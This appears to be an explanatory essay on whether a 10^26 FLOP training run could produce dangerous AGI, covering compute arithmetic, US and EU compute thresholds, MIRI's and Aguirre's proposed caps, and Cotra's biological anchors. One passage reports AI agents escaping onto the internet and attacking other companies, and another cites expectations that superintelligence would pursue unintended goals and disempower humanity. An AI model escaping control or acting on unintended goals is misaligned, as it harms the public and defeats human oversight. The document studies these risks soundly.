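# Could a 10^26 FLOP training run produce dangerous AGI within a few years, and how does algorithmic progress change the odds?

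## What a 10^26 FLOP training run is, and what the question asks

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 10^26 floating-point operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, to produce a single AI model. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or one multiplication. In 2023 a group of AI policy researchers proposed that amount as a possible sign that a model could be dangerous, and American lawmakers then based several measures on it. Developers have since trained models with more than that amount. Whether such a run could produce a general AI system able to cause a catastrophe is still disputed, and the answer changes over time because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

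### What the operations do

A language model consists largely of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the training program runs a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), through the model. It compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Then, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Each answer from the finished model takes further computation, called inference, which does not count towards the training total. However, letting a model reason at length before it answers can substantially improve its results.

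A rule of thumb gives the total for pre-training:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to change each parameter takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole training run.

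DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how the estimate works. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so N is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 10^26 run is about thirty times as large. A developer could reach 10^26 with, for example, 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens.

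The rule omits post-training and the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Omitting post-training hardly mattered in 2024. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, with 14% the largest case they knew of for a general model, and advised regulators to count only pre-training. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so counting only pre-training can now badly understate the size of a run. Training compute is better defined as the total, including post-training.

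### Chips, days and dollars

FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip is a reasonable working figure.

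At that rate, 100,000 H100s together deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and complete 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. That is about 69 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary with the contract and the year, but at an assumed $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $140 million, and at $3 it costs a little over $200 million. These figures exclude salaries, data, and the trial runs and failures before the final run. Older hardware is much slower. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, the H100's predecessor, completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed, so 10,000 of them would need about a year at that speed.

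OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of 10^26. When 10^26 FLOP entered the policy debate, a run of that size would have used several times as much compute as any model on the market, and a handful of companies could have afforded it.

### Where the number came from

The proposal appeared in July 2023, in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They wanted a legal definition of models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They saw no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would have such capabilities, and they declined to make a firm recommendation. One option they listed was a "simple approach" that would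 treat any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. They argued that compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities, that developers know the figure before training starts, and that anyone who can afford such a run can also afford to comply with rules. A footnote puts the cost of the run at nearly $100 million or more.

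In the same appendix, Anderljung and colleagues also suggested exempting every model below 10^26 FLOP, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. Such an exemption requires only that models below the threshold are very probably harmless. This is a weaker claim than saying that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, because the danger could begin well above that level.

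They also saw that with any fixed threshold, the chance that a model under it is dangerous rises over time, because the same amount of compute produces more capability each year. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 made the figure official (Federal Register, 2023). It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department was to replace these defaults with its own conditions and keep them up to date. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. At full speed, such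 a cluster would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in under twelve days. Commentators often confuse total operations with operations per second. SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* gave the threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the order's threshold for clusters.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead calls for classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models the government should look at before release, and for companies to take part voluntarily.

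States kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and lawmakers struggled while drafting it with the problem that the 2023 paper had raised. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the versions. The May 2024 text covered models above 10^26 FLOP and also any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024, so it would have covered smaller and smaller runs as methods improved. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance clause and added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted large runs as chips became cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

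Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the act, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that used more than 10^26 operations, including those for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition.

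New York followed with its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute, as well as smaller models given a frontier model's abilities through "distillation" costing at least $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. A March 2026 amendment adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

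| Measure | Compute test | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Above 10^25: presumption of systemic risk | In force; the European Commission can amend the number |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Above 10^26 and above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Above 10^26, post-training included | In force since January 2026 |
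| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | Above 10^26, post-training included | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties, also starting in January 2027, and adds outside audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. As of December 2026, the legal force of the 10^26 threshold in the US comes from state laws, and even these are not secure, because an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. All these measures require reports, published plans or safety assessments. None bans a run of this size, though some campaigners want governments to.

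### Why 10^26 and not some other figure

Little has been written about why lawmakers chose 10^26. Heim and Koessler describe the American threshold as "designed to capture future models". In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it, while the EU's 10^25 threshold already covered several. They say a regulator would choose 10^26 if it believed that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after post-training. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, gave a similar reason in a letter quoted by SecurityWeek, calling the threshold a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". The stated reason for SB 53's threshold was more about money. The California Legislature's analysis quotes the bill's author as saying that the threshold limits the law to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

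Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, told SecurityWeek that the flop count was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, found "no clear scientific support" for using such a figure as a proxy for risk. The two statements are compatible. Nobody in these documents starts from what a dangerous system would have to do and calculates the compute it would need. Policymakers set the threshold a little above the models of 2023, at a training cost high enough to spare small developers, and 10^26 is a round number in that range. Its use in law is therefore no evidence that danger begins there, and crossing it without disaster does little to refute people who worry about runs of this size.

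### What would count as dangerous

The legal definitions are too broad for this question. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon is one way to qualify. A model could therefore meet the definition just by supplying expert-level information to a human who plans and carries out the attack.

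Dangerous AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a general system that clears at least one of two bars. A system clears the direct bar if it could itself cause a catastrophe as large as the disruption of "key societal functions on a global scale" that Anderljung and colleagues described. It clears the research bar if it could do enough AI research to produce a successor that clears the direct bar.

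A model might clear only the research bar if it were excellent at writing code and running experiments but poor at everything else a catastrophe would take. A laboratory could then train its successor on ten or a hundred times as much compute, or with algorithms the first model had discovered. Someone who thinks direct danger requires 10^28 FLOP can therefore consistently agree that a 10^26 run might start the process. Both bars concern what a system could do. The amount of training compute doesn't settle whether the system would try to cause harm or whether its developer could stop it.

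### A requirement that falls over time

Call the least training compute that would yield dangerous AGI, with the algorithms and data of a given year, the compute requirement for that year. To compare runs from different years, researchers use effective compute:

E = C × A(t)

C is the run's training compute, and A(t), the efficiency gain, is the factor by which better algorithms and data have cut the compute needed for a fixed capability since a reference year, when A equals 1. If methods have become ten times as efficient since then, a 10^26 FLOP run has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP. The discarded clause in SB 1047 set a threshold on effective compute without using the term, with 2024 as the reference year.

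Let R₀ be the compute requirement in the reference year. A run is large enough when C × A(t) reaches R₀, so the requirement in year t is R₀ / A(t). If R₀ is 10^28 FLOP, a 10^26 FLOP run becomes large enough once A reaches 100. That takes a little over four years if efficiency triples every year, and between six and seven if it doubles. If R₀ is 10^31 FLOP and efficiency triples every year, it takes more than ten years. These rates are only illustrative. R₀ matters at least as much as the rate of progress, and it is far harder to measure because nobody has yet built the system in question.

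The formula simplifies in several ways. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute always refers to some measure of performance, and that researchers don't agree on which measure to use or at what stage of a model's life to apply it. An efficiency gain in predicting text need not equal the gain in writing software, let alone in whatever skills dangerous AGI requires. Writing A as a function of time alone also assumes that a new method helps small and large runs equally. Finally, the formula assumes that R₀ exists. If the methods of the reference year could never have produced dangerous AGI at any scale, no efficiency factor can give the compute required today, and the requirement would drop from infinity to some finite number when somebody found the missing idea.

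With these definitions, the question has two parts: how likely it is that the compute requirement is already at or below 10^26 FLOP, and how fast that likelihood is rising. Existing models are imperfect evidence on the first part. The requirement is the least compute that would suffice when a developer uses the year's methods well, so a harmless model from a 10^26 FLOP run may only mean that its developer used them badly or aimed at something else. The second part depends on both the growth rate of A(t) and how much of one's probability for R₀ lies just beyond the reach of today's methods. Two people who agree on the pace of algorithmic progress can still disagree about the next few years if one thinks a tenfold gain would probably be enough and the other expects to need a factor of a million.

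## The case that a run of this size could be enough

Few people claim to know that a 10^26 FLOP run would produce dangerous AGI. Those who believe it's possible mostly argue that nobody can rule it out and that a mistake would be fatal. The most detailed statement of this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the risks of superhuman AI since the 2000s and now campaigns for an international halt. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in California's law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute more than two years earlier. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also wants a ceiling, but one a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

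In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worry most about artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect that such a system, built with today's methods, would pursue unintended goals and could permanently disempower humanity. Their treaty also aims to stop development before it produces an AGI that could automate AI research, since that might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. On this view, a 10^26 FLOP run would only have to produce an AGI capable of automating AI research to be dangerous.

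### Nobody can calculate the requirement

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that this was far too little. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance what happens at which level of capability, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. He wanted governments to cap training compute, though he didn't name a figure, and to lower the cap as algorithms improved.

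The technical grounds for this ignorance are in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The field's best-known forecasting tool is the scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text:

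L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Kaplan's team found that when model size and data are well balanced, L is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%.

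A developer can therefore run small experiments, extend the curve and predict a large model's loss quite well, but can infer little from the loss alone about what the model could do. If loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8, the model's uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of about seven equally likely options to about six. A developer can't work out from that whether the model could run a research programme or take down a power grid.

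MIRI considers two ways to connect a model's loss with its ability. The first is to estimate how low the loss must go before readers can't distinguish the model's text from a human's. The second is to show that loss, or compute itself, tracks scores on standard tests, but this also requires showing that the tests track real-world ability, which MIRI calls notoriously difficult. Even if the connection is good, the resulting curve holds only for the algorithms and data used in the experiments. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt actually froze algorithms and data. While both are improving rapidly, it sees no way to extend today's curves to the whole field precisely enough to set a safety limit.

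This part of the case is hard to dispute, but it counts against confident alarm as much as confident reassurance. If nobody can derive the requirement, nobody can show that it lies above 10^26 FLOP, or that it lies near 10^26 rather than 10^30. Someone who thought the requirement equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 10^26 and 10^36 would give a one-in-ten chance that it lies between 10^26 and 10^27. A much higher probability for that range would need a positive reason to think that a run of about this size is enough.

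### A hundred human upbringings

One such reason, which MIRI's post doesn't use, comes from the human brain, the only general intelligence anyone has seen at work. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals passing between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and the average synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce what each signal does, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith checked this against other approaches, such as comparing artificial networks with well-studied pieces of the visual system. He concluded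 that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, or roughly a billion. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain therefore does about 10^24 FLOP between birth and the age of thirty, by which time some people are capable AI researchers. On that figure a 10^26 FLOP run amounts to a hundred human upbringings. The result depends heavily on where in Carlsmith's range the truth lies:

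| Brain's computing speed | FLOP in thirty years | Lifetimes in a 10^26 FLOP run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 100 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | 1 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 | 0.0001 |

A model equivalent to one well-educated adult would not threaten civilisation by itself, but its developer could run many copies. A cluster of 100,000 H100s delivers about 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s, enough to run 40,000 brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each. A laboratory that suddenly gained 40,000 researchers able to work around the clock could plausibly clear the research bar.

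However, developers passed the lifetime figure some time ago. DeepSeek-V3 used about three lifetimes' worth of compute and GPT-4 about twenty, and neither could replace a thirty-year-old researcher. So if 10^15 FLOP/s is right, 10^24 FLOP is enough for a brain but wasn't enough with the training methods of 2023 and 2024. The brain also learns from far less text. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 45,000 times as many. People also learn by seeing, touching and acting, but it's unclear how much of the gap that explains.

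Evolution probably explains a good deal of it. Over more than 500 million years, natural selection shaped the brain's wiring, its drives and the rules by which it learns. Counting computation only from birth leaves this out. If developers had to repeat much of that search by brute computation, dangerous AGI would require far more than 10^24 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra therefore used the lifetime figure in her 2020 forecast alongside other anchors that come out much higher.

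The human genome, however, has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up several hundred times as much storage. So evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained model. It must have passed on something compact, closer to a design for a learner. Human researchers are searching for designs too, and the computation they use in the search doesn't count towards the run that finally applies the design. In terms of effective compute, evolution's work belongs mostly in A(t), the efficiency of the methods, and only the learning after birth belongs in C.

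If Carlsmith's central figure is about right, some way of learning reaches human ability with roughly 10^24 FLOP, so it is physically possible to do so with far less than 10^26 FLOP. The comparison doesn't show when anyone will find such a method, or that the methods of 2026 come close.

### How close current models seem

MIRI's more direct reason for worry is that existing models already look close to some of the abilities it fears. In November 2025 it noted that AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotes from inside the companies suggested that AI was speeding up AI development considerably. MIRI thought it plausible that AI systems could do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years, and cited OpenAI's plan for a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

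Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, had made much the same case that March. He cited forecasters with good track records who gave AGI, by some definition, a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. Planning, originality and continual learning were still weak in AI systems, he wrote, but all existed to some degree, and researchers already knew techniques likely to improve them. Companies were also on course to use orders of magnitude more compute within several years. That growth counts against a run of fixed size being enough, because forecasts of AGI's arrival already assume larger runs, and someone could accept every date Aguirre gives and still expect the first AGI to need 10^28 FLOP.

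The evidence on research is much more relevant to dangerous AGI than the evidence on weapons, because a human would still have to carry out a weapons attack. If a model trained on a few times 10^26 FLOP can almost do the work of an AI researcher, meeting the research bar can't take much more compute than that, and a few years of better methods could bring the requirement below 10^26 FLOP.

The strength of this argument depends on how near "almost" is. MIRI concedes that evaluations are poor evidence of what models can do. Test results often fail to carry over to real conditions, and testers may not get a model to show everything it can do. MIRI mainly fears that tests miss abilities, but they can also overstate them. A model that does well on tidy tasks lasting a few hours may still be unable to keep a research project going for months.

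Events since then have made MIRI's leaders more worried. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of that name, describes how Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation-state, and how OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet and attacked other companies in the summer of 2026. These incidents are better evidence about the direct bar than about research ability, because the systems did damage without instructions. How much they imply about a 10^26 FLOP run also depends on how much compute those models took to train. If the models needed ten times as much, a 10^26 FLOP run might produce something considerably weaker for now.

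### Driving through fog

MIRI argues that this kind of uncertainty is a reason to stop. It compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is, and who should therefore brake hard. Soares, MIRI's president, makes a similar comparison in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame. He says that if a bus goes over a cliff, a tree on the cliff face might catch it, but the sensible thing is to stop the bus before debating the exact odds.

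Much of the argument depends on how bad the outcome could be. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues call even 10% unacceptable. They point out that societies take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

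One can write the argument as a comparison of expected costs. Let q be the chance that a particular run clears one of the two bars, r the chance that a catastrophe follows if it does, L the loss in that catastrophe, and B the benefit of going ahead. Stopping the run is then the better choice when

q × r × L > B

With q at 1% and r at 10%, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a single run would cause 8 million expected deaths. That is alarming even if a 10^26 FLOP run is unlikely to produce dangerous AGI, and it would still be alarming if q were a good deal smaller.

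But the expert estimates don't give a value for q, the quantity in dispute here. They concern AI progress as a whole, or what would follow once machines outperform people. MIRI gives no probability that a 10^26 FLOP run would be enough. The fog image also depends on there being a cliff. Many researchers who expect AGI soon don't expect it to end in extinction, and for them r is far below 10%.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty also has drawbacks. It would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think it would open fewer than the present course does. The argument from caution can't set the limit by itself, because as long as q is above zero, it applies to a run of 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP too. To choose a limit, MIRI has to combine that argument with a judgement about which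 runs have been safe so far and how quickly that will change.

### Limits a thousandfold apart

Aguirre accepts most of these premises but arrives at a very different limit. He proposes it in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, and gives more detail in the essay's *Appendixes*. MIRI's figures date from November 2025 and are unchanged in its May 2026 *Summary*.

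| | MIRI | Keep the Future Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned training | Above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 for post-training | Above 10^27 FLOP |
| Oversight of smaller runs | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | Registration above 10^25 FLOP |
| Running models | Existing models stay in use | No more than 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Chip clusters | Above 16 H100s or equivalent: only in monitored facilities | Above 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s: regular remote permission |
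| Changing the limits | A technical body, with a US and Chinese veto | An international agency, with its member states |

The gap exists mainly because the two limits serve different purposes. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He says that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. For AGI, he would instead require licences for developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous, and hold those developers liable for any harm the systems caused, with personal liability for executives in the worst cases. So his 10^27 FLOP cap doesn't imply that a 10^26 FLOP run is safe. Such a run could stay within the cap and still produce dangerous AGI.

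MIRI has no such confidence in regulators. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Licensing can't work if no applicant could show that an AI system is safe and no official could check the claim. MIRI therefore wants the compute limit itself to prevent both superintelligence and AGI that could automate research, which requires a much lower limit.

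Aguirre and MIRI also chose their limits differently. Aguirre set his above every model that existed in March 2025, so no company would have had to give up anything it had already built. He says a higher or lower figure might be justified as people learn more about how capability grows with compute. MIRI deliberately set its limit below the frontier. The limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a little under the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24), both near the frontier in 2025. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI expects the treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and by then a 10^24 FLOP model will be more capable than one from 2025. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent pace is much faster.

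MIRI would also restrict research on more efficient algorithms. Inspectors would check that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only methods from before the treaty. MIRI describes the two limits as gambles that nobody can train a superintelligence on 10^24 FLOP with pre-treaty methods, or on 10^22 FLOP even with methods discovered in secret. Aguirre would rather have the international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, though he admits that if they improve fast enough, a compute limit won't stay useful for long.

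MIRI's low limits are harder to enforce than higher ones would be. MIRI grants that inspectors would notice a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips much more easily than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000. Someone with 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities, would need about 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI thinks inspectors might detect a run that long but doubts they could reliably find every cluster of that size.

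In practice the gap is somewhat less than a thousandfold, because Aguirre also counts the computation used to prepare the data and, for a distilled model, to train the larger model whose outputs it learns from. A run that its developer reports as a few times 10^26 FLOP could come much closer to 10^27 under his rules.

Aguirre wants to limit how fast AI systems operate as well as how capable they become. His cap of 10^20 FLOP/s for running models is also the speed at which President Biden's 2023 order made a computing cluster reportable. On Carlsmith's central estimate, that speed matches the computing power of 100,000 human brains, so the cap would still allow a very large AI workforce.

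In his appendixes, Aguirre proposes that developers of small models could escape the strictest liability by showing that they had stayed below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than his caps. For training, this threshold would be 10^26 FLOP or less. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested exempting models below 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Aguirre might accept a developer's claim that a model just under 10^26 is harmless because it is small, but he would not accept that claim for a 10^27 model.

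### Larger runs without a catastrophe

Critics of MIRI's treaty point out that runs several times larger than 10^26 FLOP have already taken place and nothing terrible has happened. When the treaty appeared, the research group Epoch AI estimated the largest at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One critic used that figure to work out how many chips governments could safely leave unmonitored. With a tenfold improvement in algorithms, a developer would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match today's frontier. 64 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about fifty years to perform that much computation, so the critic concluded that a cluster of that size, four times MIRI's limit, would be no cause for concern.

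MIRI replied that its training limit is 10^24 FLOP and that this largely explains the disagreement. The critic leaves a tenfold safety margin below the largest run so far, while MIRI leaves a 500-fold margin. They agree about the record itself, and MIRI wrote in November 2025 that it believed frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". It wants the larger margin because algorithms will improve before the treaty takes effect, some research may continue in secret afterwards, and MIRI doesn't know how far above the present frontier the danger begins.

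Past harmless runs are evidence that a run of a fixed size would be harmless, but that evidence weakens as methods improve. Suppose a developer used the best methods available in mid-2025 for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run and got a harmless model. Dangerous AGI would then have required more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP with those methods. If efficiency triples each year, it improves fivefold in about eighteen months, so a 10^26 run would match the earlier run's effective compute around the end of 2026. Until then, the earlier run is a reason to expect a 10^26 run to be harmless. Afterwards it no longer is, though newer and larger runs that prove harmless would extend the reassurance. At the same pace, it would be more than five years before a 10^24 run could match the earlier run, which is the benefit of MIRI's wider margin.

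Soares gave MIRI's current view in the Exame interview, published in September 2026. He said today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. The danger begins when they would succeed, because nobody would get a second chance to learn from the mistake. So even after the summer's incidents, he doesn't think existing models are dangerous in the sense MIRI cares about. He attributes this to their limited ability, not to good behaviour, so a clean record gives him little comfort. If he is right, people would see no catastrophe before the run that caused one, whether dangerous AGI needed 10^26 FLOP or 10^30.

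## The case that far more compute is needed

MIRI doubts that anyone can calculate the compute requirement, but several researchers have tried, and their central estimates are between a million and ten billion times larger than 10^26 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. Her colleague Tom Davidson extended it in 2023, and in the same year Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI used a method that doesn't depend on biology. All of them based their estimates on the algorithms of a particular year and expected the requirement to fall afterwards. They thought a 10^26 FLOP run would very probably be too small with the methods of 2020 or 2023, which leaves open whether it would be enough with better methods.

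### From a brain to a training run

To compare a 10^26 FLOP run with a hundred human upbringings is to assume that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a child. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, thought this unlikely. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) She mostly used the brain as a guide to how large the finished model must be, and worked out the cost of training from the amount of data that artificial networks need. Her main formula is

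Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does for each second of experience, at the pace a human would live through it. P is the number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of examples the model must learn from, and H is the length of one example in seconds of experience.

Cotra's central value for F is 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, to allow for the crudeness of 2020 network designs. She used the usual ratio between a network's computation and its parameters to get a P of about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. She put α at about 0.8 and K at about 1,700, based on how data needs had grown with model size. With these values, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need about 6.5 × 10^14 examples.

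Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was H, which she calls the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience a model must go through before it is possible to determine whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts text has a horizon of one token because it gets feedback after every token, while a model that spends years of experience on a theorem or a novel and gets feedback only at the end has a horizon of years. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

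Cotra took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. She doubted that researchers could write a good enough learning rule by hand, so training would have to produce a model that learned quickly. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years, so she used a similar period as the naive default for the horizon length, H.

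Cotra also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Human trainers can reward a promising step immediately. Long arguments are made of short steps, which a model can learn separately. Some skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones.

The central values give 10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14), or about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, if each example lasts a year, and about 2 × 10^32 FLOP if each lasts half a minute. Cotra ran the calculation with a wide range of values for every input and got medians of about 10^38 and 10^31, respectively.

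The formula also offered an explanation for why no model in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra estimated that a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, learning from hour-long examples, would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to gain that ability. Training it would have cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had trained one.

### The six anchors

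Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three other anchors. For each of the six, she estimated how much compute 2020 methods would need if that anchor were right, and how likely it was to be right.

| Anchor | Basis | Median, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
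| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
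| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra reached the evolution figure by multiplying 10^16 seconds of evolutionary time by 10^25 FLOP per second, her estimate for the nervous systems of all the animals alive at any one time alongside our ancestors. She took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal and assumed that 10^21 were alive at any time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the resulting distribution spans more than twenty orders of magnitude.

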